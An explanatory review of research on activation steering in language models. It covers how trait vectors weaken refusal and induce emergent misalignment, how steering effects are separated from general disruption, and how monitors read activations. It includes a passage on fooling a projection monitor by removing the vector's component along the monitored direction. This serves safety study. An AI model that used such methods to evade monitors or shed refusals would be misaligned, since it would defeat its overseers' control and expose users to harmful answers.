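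Given the finding about prompts, an operator whose system prompt firmly describes a kind and patient assistant might unknowingly weaken a vector that steers the model toward callousness. But Panickssery and colleagues found that the effects of a prompt and a vector add up when both push toward the same behavior, so a system prompt that describes a hard-nosed negotiator could strengthen the vector's effect.

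## Does steering one trait damage other behaviour?

A vector made for one trait can change how a model behaves in unrelated situations. Most of the evidence concerns refusal. Steering towards a harmless or even admirable trait makes some models answer harmful requests they would otherwise decline, but has almost no effect on others.

Some spillover is unsurprising because trait vectors overlap. *Persona Non Grata* measured this overlap by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.44, so moving an activation one unit towards conscientiousness also moves it 0.44 units towards agreeableness. The same change moves it 0.36 units away from neuroticism. Three other models showed a similar pattern.

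### The same personas, prompted and steered

The main experiment in *Persona Non Grata* used 25 personas. Ten raise or lower a single Big Five trait, ten combine several, four represent the Dark Triad, and one is neutral. The researchers gave each persona to a model through a system prompt, the same prompt plus five sample exchanges, or steering. They sent the model about 380 harmful requests from eight areas, including medicine, fraud, cybersecurity and violence. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, marked each answer as safe or unsafe. Across four models, this gave 5,568 judged conditions, each covering one persona, one method and one area in a single run.

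The unsafe-response rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that the classifier marks as unsafe. Averaged over the personas, it came out as follows:

| Model | Neutral prompt | Persona prompts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.3% | 17.3% | 61.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.7% | 31.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.8% | 25.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4.3% | 28.9% | 3.5% |

Steering was by far the more dangerous method for Llama, while prompting was more dangerous for the other three models. *Persona Non Grata* concludes that a safety test using only one method can miss a model's main weakness. The Llama result supports this well, since testing only prompts would have revealed less than a third of the problem.

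The paper also suggests that the safety mechanisms of Gemma and the larger Qwen resist steering, but the evidence for this is weaker. Their steered rates are almost the same as their rates under a neutral prompt and hardly vary between personas. On Gemma, all 24 steered personas fall between 9.5% and 11.7%. This could happen because the models' safety training withstood the vectors, or because the vectors were too weak to have an effect. The researchers used the same steering strength for all four models and checked only on Llama that it produced the intended personality.

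A low average across personas can hide one bad combination of traits. In the smaller Qwen, most steered personas stayed below 14%, but an organised, outgoing and unfriendly "competitive achiever" reached 44.5%, compared with 10.0% when the same persona was prompted instead of steered.

### The kind and careful persona

One persona tested on Llama combined high conscientiousness with high agreeableness. With a system prompt describing somebody organised, thorough, efficient, sympathetic, kind and warm, the model gave unsafe answers to 3.8% of the harmful requests. With the corresponding vectors, it gave unsafe answers to 81.8%, the highest rate of any steered persona. The Dark Triad composite reached 66.2%. The rate for the conscientious and agreeable persona rose in all eight areas.

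The answers were coherent. When asked for ways to plagiarise without getting caught, the prompted model politely declined, but the steered model described plagiarism as "a vital aspect of academic and professional work" and began a structured list of advice. For a careless persona, the figure moved in the opposite direction, falling from 41.4% when prompted to 29.5% when steered, and the model refused the same question in a single sentence.

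To test whether steering was simply a stronger intervention than prompting, the researchers had another model rate the personality shown in answers to 50 everyday prompts, under prompting and under five steering strengths. The strength used in the main experiment matched prompting most closely on average across three personas. The match was rough for the kind persona, with a gap of 0.41 on a scale from −2 to 2, and a slightly lower strength would have fitted it better.

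They also tested five personas at strengths from a quarter of the main setting to double it. At the lowest strength, the average unsafe-response rate was only 11.3%, lower than under prompting, yet the personas still ranked in nearly the reverse of their order under prompting. The kind persona was at least as unsafe as the careless one at every strength, so excessive strength probably doesn't explain the reversal between these two.

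The total length of the steering vector doesn't explain the difference in damage either, since the Dark Triad composite is longer than the kind persona and did less damage. The kind persona adds two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.44 between them, so their sum has length √(2 + 2 × 0.44) ≈ 1.7. The Dark Triad composite adds five vectors, and their sum has a length of about 2.3, based on the reported cosines.

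Across all 24 personas on Llama, the rank correlation between prompted and steered rates was −0.37 (p = 0.07). This is weak and could be chance, so it doesn't show that steering reverses the whole ranking of personas. More generally, 22 of the 24 personas were less safe when steered than when prompted.

The researchers also tested two 32-billion-parameter models that write out their reasoning before they answer, which evidently doesn't protect a model by itself. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the kind persona again had the highest steered rate, 60.0%, against 25.6% for the Dark Triad composite. These rates were measured at four times the usual strength, but in a smaller check at the usual strength, the kind persona's rate was still higher than the careless one's, 51.2% against 33.8%. QwQ-32B averaged 9.3% under steering and showed no such pattern.

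### How much the refusal direction explains

*Persona Non Grata* offers a geometric explanation for why steering towards a trait can also weaken refusal. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single direction in activation space largely controls whether a chat model refuses. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the model's mean activation on harmless instructions from its mean activation on harmful ones. Adding it makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model comply. If a trait vector points partly against the refusal direction, steering towards the trait also steers the model away from refusal.

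In Llama, conscientiousness points against refusal more than any other trait does. The table compares each trait's cosine with the unsafe-response rates when the researchers steered that trait up or down on its own:

| Trait | Cosine with refusal direction | Steered up | Steered down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.090 | 81.0% | 40.7% |
| Conscientiousness | −0.164 | 77.2% | 29.5% |
| Extraversion | −0.025 | 48.0% | 62.5% |
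| Agreeableness | −0.105 | 72.3% | 45.3% |
| Neuroticism | +0.079 | 8.7% | 62.5% |

The sign of the cosine between a trait's direction and the refusal direction correctly predicts which end of the trait's scale is more dangerous for four of the five traits. The exception is extraversion, which is almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the theory predicts little for it.

Each cosine is small, but the researchers added the vectors at eight successive layers, over which the cosines add up to −1.36 for conscientiousness and −1.29 for agreeableness. If the model carried each addition forward unchanged, the kind persona would end up about 2.6 units further from refusal. That is a sizeable shift, since the refusal direction, before scaling, is 2.5 units long at the first of these layers and grows to 7.7 at layer 24.

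But the refusal direction can't be the whole explanation. Reversing a vector flips the sign of its cosine with the refusal direction, so if steering a trait up weakens refusal, steering it down should strengthen it. But all ten single-trait personas in the table exceed the neutral prompt's 3.3%, with an average of about 53%. Much of the damage seems not to depend on whether the trait is steered up or down. The paper reports no test with random vectors, which other researchers have found can also weaken refusal.

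### An audit of vectors unrelated to refusal

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for the same mechanism in vectors for behaviours not explicitly linked to refusal, such as sycophancy, hallucination, openness and claims of self-awareness. They used contrastive activation addition to build the vectors for six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The models came from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, all earlier generations than those in the previous experiment. They tested the models on harmful requests, presented either plainly or inside one of two simple, well-known prompt templates that make refusal harder.

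For plain requests, steering typically changed the unsafe-response rate by less than 15 percentage points. With the templates, it raised the rate by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. Steering thus seems to weaken or strengthen the model's defence against attacks, and testing only plain requests would have missed most of the effect.

The meaning of a behaviour did not reliably predict how steering towards it would affect safety. Steering towards sycophancy and openness generally made the models less safe, which is plausible for traits that involve going along with people. But vectors for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems both lowered the rate of unsafe responses.

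Overlap with the refusal direction was a much better guide. For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a straight line:

change in unsafe-response rate per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ cos(v, r)

where v is the steering vector and r the refusal direction. Under one of the templates, the line accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the six models. It accounted for almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. In Qwen 32B, γ₁ was −193, meaning that a vector whose cosine was lower by 0.1 raised the rate by about 19 points more per unit of strength. In Llama 2 7B the corresponding figure was under 4 points.

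Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to this overlap. They may be right, but cosine similarity doesn't account for vector length, and the same steering strength changes activations more in a model with longer vectors.

A correlation, however strong, doesn't establish that the overlap causes the damage. To test this, they removed the overlapping part of each vector before steering:

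v⊥ = v − (v · r) r

where r has length 1. If the overlap were fully responsible, this should have eliminated the effect on safety. It reduced the average shift by about 15–25% in the five larger models and by 11% in Qwen 3B. So most of the effect survived the removal of the component that had predicted it so well.

They suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, so a vector that opposes one tends to oppose the others as well. Later layers could also rebuild the missing component from the rest of the vector. In either case, the vector's cosine with the refusal direction would be a useful warning sign when choosing a vector, but subtracting that direction would be a poor fix.

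Steering also changed how often the Qwen models refused harmless requests, which ordinary users would notice. The self-awareness vector made them refuse less often, while the vector against LGBTQ rights made them refuse far more often.

### Can the safety cost be removed?

There may be a better direction to subtract than the standard refusal direction. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) used optimisation to search for one. Both had worked on the audit, so this isn't an independent check of it.

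Their method learns a direction r̂ to remove from an existing steering vector. It aims to keep refusal words, such as "cannot", at least as likely on harmful requests as they are without steering. The corrected vector must also keep answers to questions about the steered behaviour close to those the original vector produces, without increasing refusal of harmless requests. Each of these two limits has a weight that automatically grows while the correction breaks the limit and shrinks once the correction meets it.

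Li and Kasneci tested three behaviours (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) under seven attack conditions, one of which was no attack at all. The average unsafe-response rates were:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
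| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

The correction also worked against three attacks that were not used to learn it. The corrected vectors had 105% of the originals' effect on the target behaviour in the smaller Qwen, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen, although the last figure dropped to about 75% when steering towards the behaviour. With the corrected vectors, the models refused harmless questions that merely sound dangerous slightly more often, by at most about 4 points.

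So people who steer in good faith can avoid much of the safety cost, at least for these behaviours and models. The stronger claim in the paper, that the cost comes from a separable component of the vector, doesn't quite follow. Subtracting a learned direction can also add something that wasn't there before. Take the earlier two-dimensional vector v = (2, 0) and remove the direction r̂ = (0.6, −0.8):

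v − (v · r̂) r̂ = (2, 0) − 1.2 × (0.6, −0.8) = (1.28, 0.96)

The result has a second coordinate of 0.96, where the original had zero. If that coordinate stood for refusal, the correction would have added a push towards refusal, even though it appears only to remove something. This would explain why both corrected Qwen models were safer than they were without steering, a gain that deleting a harmful component shouldn't produce by itself.

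The limits on the learning were also essential. In a test on Llama with the corrigibility vector, removing both limits raised false refusals by 50 points and destroyed the intended effect. Li and Kasneci describe the damaging component as entangled with the parts of the model that carry the steering effect and appropriate refusal, so it is safer to say that the damage can be reduced than that its source can be separated out.

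### Emergent misalignment

Related research on side effects began with fine-tuning rather than trait vectors. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to answer programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society. This spread from a narrow harmful task to broadly harmful behaviour became known as emergent misalignment. Other researchers produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, and found that a very small change to the weights was enough.

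Later in 2025, researchers at OpenAI proposed that a model learns from its training text what a malicious character is like, and that narrow fine-tuning on bad answers makes it act like that character everywhere. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such fine-tuning, and found that a feature they called the "toxic persona" became more active. Steering the original model towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering a misaligned model away from it reduced the misalignment.

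If fine-tuning shifts a model's activations in a consistent direction, someone could copy that shift into the original model without changing its weights. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) did this with insecure code in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They compared the activations of the original model and a fine-tuned copy on the same text, rather than one model's activations on two texts, and added the average difference to the original.

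When steered, Qwen3.5-27B gave harmful answers to 23.3% of the requests in one benchmark of harmful requests and 35.3% in another, while the original model gave none. An answer counted only if a judge considered it both harmful and coherent. The two benchmarks cover 16 categories between them, and the rate rose in every category. Five other models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families also gave harmful answers more often when steered. Vectors from the medical, financial and sports training had a similar effect on Qwen3.5-27B.

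Steering produced higher rates than fine-tuning in all six models. The gap is small for Qwen3.5-27B, whose fine-tuned copy scored 19.8% and 28.7%. Cao and colleagues report 33.6% elsewhere in the paper for what appears to be the same steering setup that gave 23.3%, so a lead of a few points means little. The gap is much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, at 20.5% with steering against 0.6% with fine-tuning on one benchmark, and 34.0% against 8.0% on the other.

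The steered answers also contained less irrelevant programming content than the fine-tuned models' answers, so a reader would have fewer clues that the behaviour came from training on code.

When Cao and colleagues increased the steering strength, the rate of harmful answers rose to 37.4% and then fell to zero. At the strongest setting, only four of 313 answers were coherent, so the zero reflects garbled text rather than safer behaviour.

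For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on secure code and made a vector from it in the same way. Steering with this vector produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and almost every answer was coherent. This is good evidence that fine-tuning alone doesn't make the difference between a model and its original harmful. However, the researchers used the same multiplier for both vectors without equalising their lengths, so the secure-code vector may have produced no harmful answers because it gave a smaller push.

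### Changed character or lost refusal?

Cao and colleagues call their result emergent misalignment, but they measured it only with harmful requests. A model that had lost its tendency to refuse but was otherwise unchanged could get the same scores. They also note in their review of the field that an emergently misaligned model can still refuse direct harmful requests. The original finding was striking because models volunteered harmful views in reply to innocent questions, which these benchmarks don't include.

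In the secure-code experiment, the vector from the training was harmless, but the fine-tuned copy of the model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the requests in one benchmark and 15.0% in the other. It is more likely that further training of almost any kind weakens refusal somewhat, as earlier research on fine-tuning had found, than that learning to write secure code made the model malicious. Weakened refusal would also account for about half of the harmful answers from the copy trained on insecure code.

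Steering can even make a model refuse more while making its character worse. The vector against LGBTQ rights pushed models towards a discriminatory opinion and also made them refuse more, so they would appear safer on a benchmark of harmful requests. The careless persona in *Persona Non Grata* was also safer by this measure when the researchers induced it by steering instead of prompting.

The kind persona is harder to classify. Its answers were thorough, structured and eager to help, roughly what someone steering towards conscientiousness and agreeableness would want. Perhaps the trait appeared as intended, but the model stopped distinguishing between requests that deserve help and those that don't, which is dangerous but not malicious.

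Some evidence suggests that steering can change more than refusal. According to Cao and colleagues, Dunefsky and Cohan found in 2025 that vectors that made a model write vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. Berg and Lulla's Dark Triad steering changed choices in everyday scenarios with no harmful request to refuse.

Asking the same steered models harmless questions would directly distinguish between the two explanations. Models that had only lost refusal should answer normally, while models whose character had changed should sometimes give callous or manipulative answers unprompted. The difference also matters for repair. Li and Kasneci's correction aims to restore refusal, so a corrected model might decline every dangerous request and still give callous or manipulative answers in ordinary conversation.

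## Is the change due to the trait or to general disruption?

A steered model may score higher for manipulation, even on harmless questions, for several reasons. Steering may have strengthened the intended trait. It may have disrupted the model so much that many kinds of answer changed, in which case a random vector might have raised the score too. The vector may reflect an incidental feature of the examples used to build it, such as a preference for answers that begin with "No". Or the model may have barely changed, and the judge scored its answers wrongly.

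An auditor who calls the model "manipulative" is attributing the change to the trait, and in effect accusing whoever runs the model. If general disruption caused the change, a badly made vector for cheerfulness might have had the same effect. If the apparent change comes from the judge's scoring, the model doesn't need repair.

In Berg and Lulla's Dark Triad experiment, steering in either direction raised endorsement of harm, which is a reason for caution about attributing the change to the trait. When they repeated their feature search with 15 scenarios of their own, "manipulation and control" ranked first again, but only two of the top five features were the same as before. The features they would have steered with therefore depended partly on the choice of examples.

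### Matching vectors by disruption instead of length

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) developed a procedure for distinguishing a change in the trait from general disruption. Their main test case was a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, built by contrastive activation addition and added at layer 28. For each of 128 two-choice questions, they measured the model's preference for the non-sycophantic answer as the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Steering raised this difference by 4.23 on average. They then steered the same model with 960 other vectors to see how many would raise it at least as much.

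A comparison between steering vectors is fair only if they disrupt the model equally. Researchers often give the vectors equal length, but a model's output can change a lot when its activations are pushed in one direction and hardly at all when they are pushed equally far in another. Luo and colleagues instead matched the vectors by how much they changed the model's predictions on neutral text unrelated to sycophancy.

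Luo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the steered and unsteered models give every possible next token the same probability. If the unsteered model gave two tokens 50% each and the steered model gave them 71% and 29%, the divergence would be about 0.1. They adjusted the strength of each vector until the divergence on neutral text was between 0.09 and 0.11, without looking at the vector's effect on sycophancy.

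For small pushes the divergence is approximately

κ ≈ ½ α² vᵀFv

where α is the steering strength and F is a table of how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to a push in each direction. Take a model with two numbers per token, and let F be 100 for the first and 1 for the second. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same length, but at equal strength the first causes 100 times the divergence. The second needs ten times the strength to match it. A control matched only by length could therefore be far too gentle or far too harsh.

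### Three families of comparison vectors

The 960 vectors came in three families of 320:

- Isotropic vectors point in completely random directions.
- Subspace vectors are random mixtures of the eight directions along which the model's activations vary most.
- Sign-randomised vectors use the same pairs of examples as the real vector. For each pair, a coin toss decides which answer to subtract from which, and the researchers average the results.

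Isotropic random vectors are the usual control, and they are easy to outperform. Two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within about 1/√n of zero. For about 5,000 dimensions, that is around 0.014, which matches the spread that Luo and colleagues measured. Nearly every random vector is therefore almost perpendicular to the steering vector. Outperforming 320 of them shows that the steering vector does better than unrelated directions, but not whether many related directions would do just as well.

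*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that using only a random vector as a control can be misleading. It compares task vectors with other vectors of equal length. In a Qwen model, the task vector had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random vector, but three other vectors with some structure had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, only the task vector had a large effect.

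### A narrow failure and a clear one

The anti-sycophancy vector beat every isotropic and subspace vector on average effect, but four sign-randomised vectors beat it:

| Comparison family | 95th percentile of effects | Stronger than the real vector | Adjusted p | Cosine with real vector of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .00935 | 7.8% |
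| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .0156 | 25.3% |

The p-value for the last family, the sign-randomised one, is (1 + 4) / (1 + 320) = .0156. For each of the other two it is 1/321, or .00935 after tripling to correct for three comparisons. Luo and colleagues had fixed the threshold at .01 in advance, so the vector narrowly failed against the sign-randomised family. It would have passed at the 5% level that psychologists commonly use.

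The steering vector did much worse on a stricter test, which looked at the questions where it was least successful. Luo and colleagues ranked the 128 changes and took the seventh-lowest, roughly the fifth percentile. It was −1.50, so steering made the model more sycophantic on some questions. The adjusted p-values ranged from .79 to .97, which implies that about 310 of the 320 isotropic vectors did at least as well on this measure. The steering vector's higher average evidently came with larger setbacks on individual questions.

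Luo and colleagues call this a failure to establish specificity rather than evidence against it, because they don't know how large an effect must be for the stricter test to detect it. Some vectors did pass that test in a separate experiment with 512 questions. Vectors that made a model continue English text in French passed against all three families in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which belongs to a different model family. A vector against toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. All three passes could become failures if the data departed slightly from the test's statistical assumptions.

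### What the cosine finding undermines

The four sign-randomised vectors that beat the real one had cosine similarities with it of 0.80 to 0.93, so they were close copies of the vector they were supposed to be controls for. A small example shows how this happens. Suppose that three pairs of answers give the differences (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0). Their mean is (2, 0). Reversing the third pair changes the mean to

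[(2, 1) + (2, −1) − (2, 0)] / 3 ≈ (0.67, 0)

which points in exactly the same direction. It is only shorter, and raising the strength to reach the required divergence cancels that out.

More examples don't solve the problem. Reversing random pairs shrinks the part of the mean that the pairs have in common, but it shrinks the rest about as much. The typical size of the cosine is roughly

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|)

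where dᵢ is the difference for one pair, u is the direction of the real vector and rms is the root mean square. If the pairs all differ in much the same way, A is close to 1. Here it was 0.61, and the measured spread of the cosines was 0.58. Luo and colleagues found spreads from 0.44 to 0.92 across 21 combinations of layer and dataset, all from two related Qwen series.

This finding weakens the case that the effect was generic, because losing to four near-copies is little evidence about whether unrelated vectors would work. It doesn't invalidate the p-value, which rests on the separate assumption that swapping the two answers in a pair would make no difference if the vector had no real connection with sycophancy. But that assumption is doubtful, since every non-sycophantic example began with "No" and every sycophantic one with "Yes". The vector may partly push the model towards the word "No",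 and none of the three families can rule this out.

The cosine finding is also evidence against the stronger claim that the researchers had found the only direction for resisting sycophancy. Vectors whose cosine with the real vector was only about 0.3 had 73% of its effect, and those near 0.7 had 91%. Even the isotropic vectors averaged 26.5%, so disturbing this model in any direction tended to make it look somewhat less sycophantic. Reversing the steering vector moved the score by −3.90, however, so most of the effect did depend on direction. Luo and colleagues calculated these figures after seeing the results, for one behaviour at one layer of one model.

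*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) reports a broader experiment, covering seven behaviours in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and found less general disruption. The steering vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 8 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model, while random vectors matched by KL divergence raised it by an average of 0 to 1.4 points.

Shuffled vectors also had an average effect of about zero in these models, but that is less reassuring because a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the behaviour as towards it, so large effects in opposite directions cancel out. Raj also counted how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of its controls. In Llama 3.1, it beat random vectors of equal length in 91% of settings, but shuffled vectors in only 53%. These percentages are rough because each comparison had only 20 vectors.

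### Less sycophantic or more contrarian?

A vector can have a specific effect without producing the trait it is named after. Luo and colleagues tested this with 64 facts, each in one version where the user gets the fact wrong and another where the user gets it right. A model that resists sycophancy should correct the user when the user is wrong and agree when the user is right, whereas a contrarian model would disagree both times.

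One study steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite against sycophancy and scored each model's preference among complete answers and, separately, among continuations of the text. All four scores improved when the user was wrong, so a test with only mistaken users would have shown four successes. But three of the scores fell when the user was right, which suggests that steering had made the models oppose the user in general. The exception was Qwen's preference among complete answers, and even there steering did not increase accuracy with mistaken users, which was 79.7% before steering and 78.1% after.

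Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, addressed the same question using vectors not built for sycophancy. They took vectors for the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge roles from the library released with *The Assistant Axis* and compared them with a purpose-built sycophancy vector on 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion. However, they tuned the steering strength on sycophancy data.

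On average, the three role vectors reduced the model's preference for the sycophantic answer 68% as much as the purpose-built vector did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Measured by how often the model picked the sycophantic answer, the role vectors achieved only about 62% of the purpose-built vector's reduction in Qwen, but slightly more than 100% in Gemma. The Judge vector accounts for much of the shortfall in Qwen, where it shifted the preference substantially but changed few choices.

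All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, with absolute cosines below 0.17. Most random vectors are nearly perpendicular to it too, but they affect sycophancy much less than the role vectors do. So a low cosine with one sycophancy vector doesn't show that another vector is irrelevant to sycophancy. It also means an auditor can't tell from a fall in sycophancy which trait somebody steered towards.

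The role names did not reliably predict the effect of steering either. Steering towards Scientist and Contrarian made Gemma less sycophantic, but Qwen became less sycophantic only when steered away from both roles. Some of Qwen's change was probably due to general disruption. Ten random vectors of the same length reduced its preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.76 on average, with wide variation, compared with 1.93 for the three roles. In Gemma, random vectors had little effect.

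### Random vectors can weaken refusal

Disruption can also make a model look malicious. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) found that random steering led models from several families to comply with harmful requests. The paper first reported that the compliance rate rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%. A later version gives 1–13% and adds that harmless-looking sparse autoencoder features carried a comparable risk.

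A rise of this size after steering towards a dark trait is therefore weak evidence of a dark character. Researchers need to show that the trait vector produces a larger rise than random vectors that disturb the model equally. This comparison is especially important when steering a trait up and steering it down both increase harmful answers, as they did for most of the Big Five traits in Llama 3.1 8B.

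Raj found a milder example in free-text answers. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, from 1.35 out of 4 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Hallucination scores rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with both negative and positive steering. When a score rises in both directions, general disruption is a more natural explanation than the trait.

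### When the judge is wrong

Luo and colleagues also checked their automatic judge, Gemma 3 27B, against three human raters who labelled 1,368 short answers. The judge's macro-F1 was .562, well below the .80 they had required in advance, and its F1 for at least one of the main labels was zero. F1 combines how often the judge was right when it used a label with how often it used the label when it should have, and a perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 is the average across all labels, counting rare and common ones equally.

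The human raters agreed almost perfectly, so the answers were not especially ambiguous. Their labels also changed the results. On the answer scores, DeepSeek had looked merely contrarian, while Qwen had produced the one good result. On the raters' labels, steering DeepSeek raised the share of answers that stated the correct fact by 17.2 percentage points when the user was mistaken, without a loss when the user was right. In Qwen, the share with mistaken users rose by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. Nearly all the answers hit the 64-token limit, so longer ones might have given different results.

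Simple scoring rules can also fail badly. Kelkar and colleagues used a keyword scorer that classified a model's agreement that 2 + 2 = 4 as hedging, and some correct chemistry answers as refusals because they contained "As an AI". It gave a score of 9 out of 16 on factual questions to the model with the purpose-built sycophancy vector, but an AI reviewer reread the saved answers and found all 16 correct.

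Other judges have done much better. Feng and colleagues had three experts rate 200 answers for personality traits, and the experts' ratings correlated above 0.87 with those of two AI judges. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge's Big Five scores came within one point of a human's on a five-point scale in 88% of cases, but matched exactly in only 62%. A judge like that can tell a kind model from a cruel one but is less suitable for confirming a small shift, particularly if steering also changes the style of the answers and the judge consistently misrates answers in the new style.

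Many checks of the judge involve only easy cases. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), two people picked the more evil answer in each of 30 pairs and agreed with the judge on 28 and 29 of them. But the judge had scored one answer in each pair below 20 and the other above 70, so the result is little evidence of its accuracy between 40 and 50, where a partly steered model may well fall. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) compares its judge's scores with another language model's instead of with human ratings, which would miss any mistakes the two models share.

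### What a credible claim should report

Based on these results, anyone who claims to have shifted a model's trait should report at least the following:

- The effects of many comparison vectors, matched by KL divergence on neutral text. These should include vectors built from the same or similar data as well as random ones, along with their full range of effects and their cosines with the real vector.
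- The effect of the reversed vector and of several strengths, with coherence at each, since strong steering can garble the answers.
- A check for accidents in the examples, with answer letters and words such as "Yes" and "No" balanced between the two sides.
- Mirrored questions on which the intended trait and its nearest rival predict different answers. For manipulation, these could include situations in which honesty also serves the model's interests.
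- Results for individual questions and for free-text answers on new material, with the layer and strength fixed beforehand.
- The judge's agreement with human raters on steered answers, including borderline ones.
- Changes in refusal, which the vector's overlap with the refusal direction partly predicts, and in other behaviour.

Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, divide that last item into three parts. Steering should preserve general abilities, it should leave closely related behaviours unchanged, and it should still do so when the type of input changes. Most earlier studies they reviewed tested only general abilities, and a model can pass those tests yet still lose ability elsewhere. Raj chose steering strengths intended to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks. On 64 maths problems not used to choose those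 strengths, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 points, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 settings.

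## Can a shift be detected from the model's activations?

A model's operator can record its activations along with its answers, and the activations should contain evidence of steering. Finding that evidence takes only simple arithmetic if the operator knows which direction to check. It is harder if the operator has to guess the direction or has no record of the model from before the shift.

### What steering does to a monitor's score

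The simplest monitor uses a single trait direction u, scaled to length 1, and scores each activation h by its projection, h · u. The direction can be a persona vector. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes this use of persona vectors as the state of the art for people with access to a model's weights. If somebody adds αv and the monitor reads the activation afterwards, the score becomes

(h + αv) · u = h · u + α(v · u)

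Every score therefore changes by α(v · u), which is the length of the push multiplied by the cosine between v and u.

In an invented example, the push has length 4 and scores in ordinary conversations have a standard deviation of 2. If v points along u, the score rises by 4, or two standard deviations. If the cosine between v and u is 0.44, as it is between the conscientiousness and agreeableness vectors in Llama 3.1 8B, the score rises by 1.76, or 0.88 standard deviations. If the cosine is 0.014, which is typical of two unrelated directions in a large model, the score rises by about 0.03 standard deviations, too little to notice in a single conversation.

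So a monitor covers the trait its operator chose and any traits whose directions overlap with it. Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors made models less sycophantic while being nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy vector, so a sycophancy monitor at the steered layer could easily miss them. Someone who knows u can also remove the steering vector's component along u in advance, which leaves the score at that layer unchanged. Li and colleagues' audit suggests that a vector can keep most of its effect after losing one such component. Models that learn to notice when they are being steered have a similar limit. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) found that they recognise vectors made by new methods only when the directions are close to those from training.

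A monitor placed before the steered layer reads activations that the vector does not directly change, so it can detect a shift only from the words the steered model has already written. The formula is exact only at the steered layer, because later layers transform the vector.

### The Assistant Axis

An operator can measure how far a model has moved from its default character instead of choosing one trait to measure. This might catch shifts that nobody anticipated. *The Assistant Axis* describes such a measure for the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

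The researchers began with 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive. For each role, they averaged activations in much the same way as for a persona vector, using 1,200 answers to a shared set of 240 questions. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers also collected answers to the same questions from the model as its ordinary self, using neutral system prompts or none. The Assistant Axis is the difference

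a = mean(default answers) − mean(fully played roles)

A high projection on a means that the model resembles its default Assistant character, and a low one means that it resembles something else.

Such a difference can be computed for any set of roles, so the researchers checked whether this one matches the main way the role vectors vary. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The default Assistant lay only 3% of the range from the evaluator end, but near the middle of most other components. Roles had similar positions along this direction in each model, with correlations above 0.92. The direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71 at the middle layer.

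Activations reflect more than a model's character. Across nearly 19,000 answers from a dataset of real chats, the components of this "persona space" explained between 19% and 34% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest probably reflects topic and wording, which are noise for this kind of monitor.

The axis is also likely to miss some harmful shifts. When the researchers repeated the analysis with traits instead of roles, conscientious, methodical and calm were among the traits at the Assistant's end. Steering with the conscientious and agreeable vector, which made Llama 3.1 8B answer most harmful requests, might therefore leave the projection unchanged or raise it. Narcissism should be easier to detect, because the narcissist is among the roles least like the default Assistant in Gemma and Llama. The researchers didn't test either case.

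### Which conversations cause persona drift

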